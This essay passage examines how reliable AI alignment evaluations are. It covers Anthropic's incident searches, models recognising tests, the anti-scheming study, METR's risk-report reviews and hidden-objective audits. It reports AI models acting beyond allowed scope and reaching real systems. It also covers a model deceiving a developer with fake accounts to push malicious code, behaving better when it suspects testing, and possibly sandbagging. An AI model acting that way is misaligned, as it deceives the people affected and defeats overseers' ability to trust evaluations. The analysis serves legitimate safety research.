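Anthropic's search of its own records shows how hard *c* can be to estimate. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the models could have had internet access. It had used an AI agent to gather the transcripts, and the agent missed a set that should have been included. Staff came across the fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts to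 share with METR.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about one time in twenty. By the same standard as the 3/*n* rule, this check can't exclude a search that misses half of such incidents. A better check would be to plant a few hundred realistic incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic explained what its first search had missed and why, rather than using a reassuring term that would have obscured the weakness.

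METR found a similar weakness in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. It noted some minor kinds of misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that other such behaviour remained undetected.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only during it. The laboratory measurements were accurate but useless as a guide to emissions on the road. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently, without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and many tests look artificial.

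Needham and colleagues measured the first half of this problem in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one example of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing. Both people and models found the task easier when the transcript showed an agent using tools, the kind of test that matters for the rental company.

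There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. For the 2025 system card (a report published with a model) of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March 2026 was about this evaluation awareness, which METR thought might have weakened the results for Opus 4.6. It recommended investigating the awareness more deeply.

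The problem has since complicated comparisons between models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both investigated why Mythos 5 had misbehaved, and also tested other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been better trained or more aware that they were being evaluated.

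The scores can't settle such a dispute. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of situations they take to be real and never in situations they take to be tests. One recognises 20% of the tests and the other recognises 80%. Their measured rates of misbehaviour are 8% and 2%, so the second appears to misbehave a quarter as often, although the two would behave identically in deployment.

A test can also overstate how often a model would misbehave in real use, because a model that believes nobody can be hurt may do things it would refuse to do on a live system. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

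Evaluators can try to make tests harder to recognise. The rental company could replay a month of its own staff's requests on a full copy of its database, so that the agent sees the usual wording and untidy records. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there. Developers have mostly been open about the difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations.

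### The anti-scheming study

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested a way of training models not to scheme and tried to measure how much awareness of testing affected the results. Feakins and colleagues described the study's main result as an implicit argument for risk reduction.

Nobody can observe a hidden goal directly, so the researchers measured *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a stand-in for scheming. They used *deliberative alignment* to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written principles before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to be open about conflicts between its instructions.

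A model might learn to behave well only in situations like those it trained on. The researchers therefore used 26 evaluations, spanning more than 180 environments, that differed greatly from the training tasks. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

Schoen and colleagues then looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before acting, and found that it often mentioned the possibility of an alignment test. To learn whether such thoughts affected behaviour, they altered the reasoning so that the model believed it was being tested in some runs and believed the situation was real in others. Covert actions became rarer when the model believed it was being tested and more common when it didn't. Trained models also mentioned testing more often than untrained ones. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of testing had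 caused part of the fall in covert actions after training.

A hypothetical example illustrates how large that part might be. Suppose the trained o3 suspects a test in 90% of the environments and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 4% = 0.4%, which matches the measured rate. In ordinary work, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 4%. That would still be an improvement on 13%, but ten times the published figure.

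The study gives good evidence that the training greatly reduced covert actions in unfamiliar test environments but did not eliminate them. It gives weaker evidence that the training reduced them in ordinary use. It doesn't show how often models scheme, because a model may break a rule covertly out of a bad habit without pursuing any long-term goal, and a competent schemer might avoid covert actions during a test. Schoen and colleagues said they had not addressed the case of a model that deliberately pretends to be aligned.

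The vocabulary is somewhat misleading here, even though the researchers explained in the paper's abstract that covert actions were a proxy for scheming and that awareness of testing confounded the result. OpenAI announced the work under the title *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, and readers who saw only that title or a short summary would take the figures for rates of scheming.

### METR's review of a risk report

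A risk report combines many evaluations into a single judgement. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report makes eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" if it is both unknown to the company and pervasive in its effect on a model's behaviour. Four lesser claims support this one, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment assessment. In the report's headings, Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely" when it relies on any one of these alone.

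Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion if they are independent. If the odds of misalignment start at even and each of four independent pieces divides them by three, the final odds are 1 to 81, or about 1%. But if all four depend on the same false assumption, for example that models behave alike in tests and in use, they may all provide little evidence. Safeguards that can fail from a common cause have the same problem. Anthropic's four arguments are at least partly independent, because the one about training doesn't rely only on how the finished model behaves. But what the company knows about its earlier models also came largely from observing their behaviour.

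Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

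That last doubt is the most serious, because a method that would produce a low risk estimate whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence about the risk. Reviewers can still believe the conclusion for other reasons, as METR did.

"Misalignment risk is low" can mean either that the models are well aligned or that they cannot yet do catastrophic damage. Readers may assume the first, but METR thought the second was the better explanation. The two cases call for different decisions, because greater ability need not make a model dangerous if it shares its developers' goals, but a model that is safe only because it lacks ability may have an unsafe successor. Anthropic is open about this distinction in the report, where the first of the eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The one-word rating omits the distinction. According to the commentary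 for security specialists, that rating had moved from "very low" to "low" since the previous report.

METR set out the limits of its review at the start. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the process. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even careful readers of the published version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

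In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort checking companies' claims and more producing evidence, and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own view.

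An engineer might object that someone has to state a claim before anyone can know which evidence matters. Cotra would presumably answer that investigators can start from hypotheses, as scientists do, and set standards later. The two approaches are more compatible than they may seem, because a hypothesis such as "this model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching" is precise enough to test, and an answer would strengthen one of the weakest steps in a safety case.

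### From something measured to something useful

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of statement about test results. A *descriptive* statement reports what happened, for example that the coding agent issued no destructive command in 1,000 tasks. An *inferential* statement extends this result to untested cases, such as all the tasks of the same kind that the agent will ever do. An *evaluative* statement passes judgement, for example that the agent is aligned. In their medical example, even if it is certain that a new drug keeps more patients alive for three years, doctors may not call it better until they have considered its side effects.

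The 3/*n* rule covers only the step from description to inference, and only when its assumptions hold. For the step to a judgement, Bloomfield and Rushby want what they call theories, which would take evaluators "from something measured to something useful".

Their example of a theory comes from aircraft software, which engineers test to a standard called MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage). For example, a program might open a valve only if the pressure is high and the pump is off. The tests must then show that each condition can change the outcome while the other stays the same. Engineers measure whether the tests met the standard and whether they revealed any errors. If the tests met the standard and revealed none, engineers can claim that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that no input would ever trigger. This inference is legitimate because there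 is an accepted account of why such tests would expose unreachable code. Once specialists have examined that account, other engineers can cite it in their own assurance cases without arguing for it again.

A comparable theory for the coding agent would have to explain why an agent that behaves well in certain tests must have the goals its developers intended, or at least how often that inference is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby ask in particular for ways to extrapolate from tested situations and simplified models to the systems people use.

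Researchers can begin to estimate an evaluation's error rate by planting a fault and checking whether evaluators find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its training data or internal workings, did not. Four teams are too few for a reliable rate, and a goal that arises by accident might be harder to find than a planted one. Still, an evaluator who had found 290 of 300 varied planted goals could say something definite about how far to trust a clean result, which hardly anyone can do at present.

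Anthropic's report states some of the missing steps as claims. Its seventh claim is that "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the routes to harm that matter. Dependability engineers would call this completeness of the hazard analysis and would expect a systematic method behind it. Anthropic gives the assumption its own number and section, which at least makes it easy to challenge.

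The vocabulary hides more when somebody reports an evaluation in a single word. The term "alignment assessment" describes the useful claim people hope to make rather than what testers measured, which might be "robustness to rewording" or "covert actions in 180 environments". An evaluator could describe the result in the same words as the measurement, replacing "the agent passed its alignment evaluation" with "the agent issued no destructive command in 1,000 practice tasks". Readers would then see how much remained to be argued.

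### What evaluations can show

AI developers can reply that they seldom use alignment evaluations to prove a model safe, and that the evaluations are valuable for other purposes. The best established of these is showing that a problem exists. In nine of the Institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11% and 35%. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These results are enough evidence that it can deceive strangers when it has internet access and a task to finish, even without a theory of its goals.

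People may still dispute what the problem is. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, one of which is about a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress on incidents of unauthorised hacking by Claude. The company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The older engineering vocabulary would have helped here. Connecting the test to the internet was a fault, and so, perhaps, was whatever in the model's training led it to continue once there were signs that the systems were real. An accident can require both faults, so finding the first doesn't rule out the second.

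Evaluations can also compare models, or one model before and after a change. A comparison needs weaker assumptions than an absolute rate, because an error that affects both sides equally may cancel out. If the judge misses half of all covert actions by any model, a drop from 13% to 0.4% is still thirtyfold. Awareness of testing doesn't cancel so easily, because training may change how often a model recognises a test as well as how it behaves. The disagreement over the newer Claude models shows this problem. Developers who rely on a comparison should therefore report awareness alongside it, as Schoen and colleagues did.

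The third use is to support claims that a model is unable to do something, and METR's agreement with Anthropic rested largely on one such claim. These claims avoid much of the difficulty about goals, but not all of it. A model might deliberately perform badly to hide what it can do (*sandbagging*), so an evaluator has to show that the model was trying. Even then, the tests support the claim only while they remain too hard for the latest models. The commentary for security specialists reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models could automate AI research have *saturated*, meaning that models now do too well on them for the scores to show a limit.

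Anthropic still rated that risk low in August. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) did not think the evidence adequately supported that rating. Anthropic gave METR much more access for the August report, including a private version and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which a developer can no longer base its argument for low risk on what its models cannot do.
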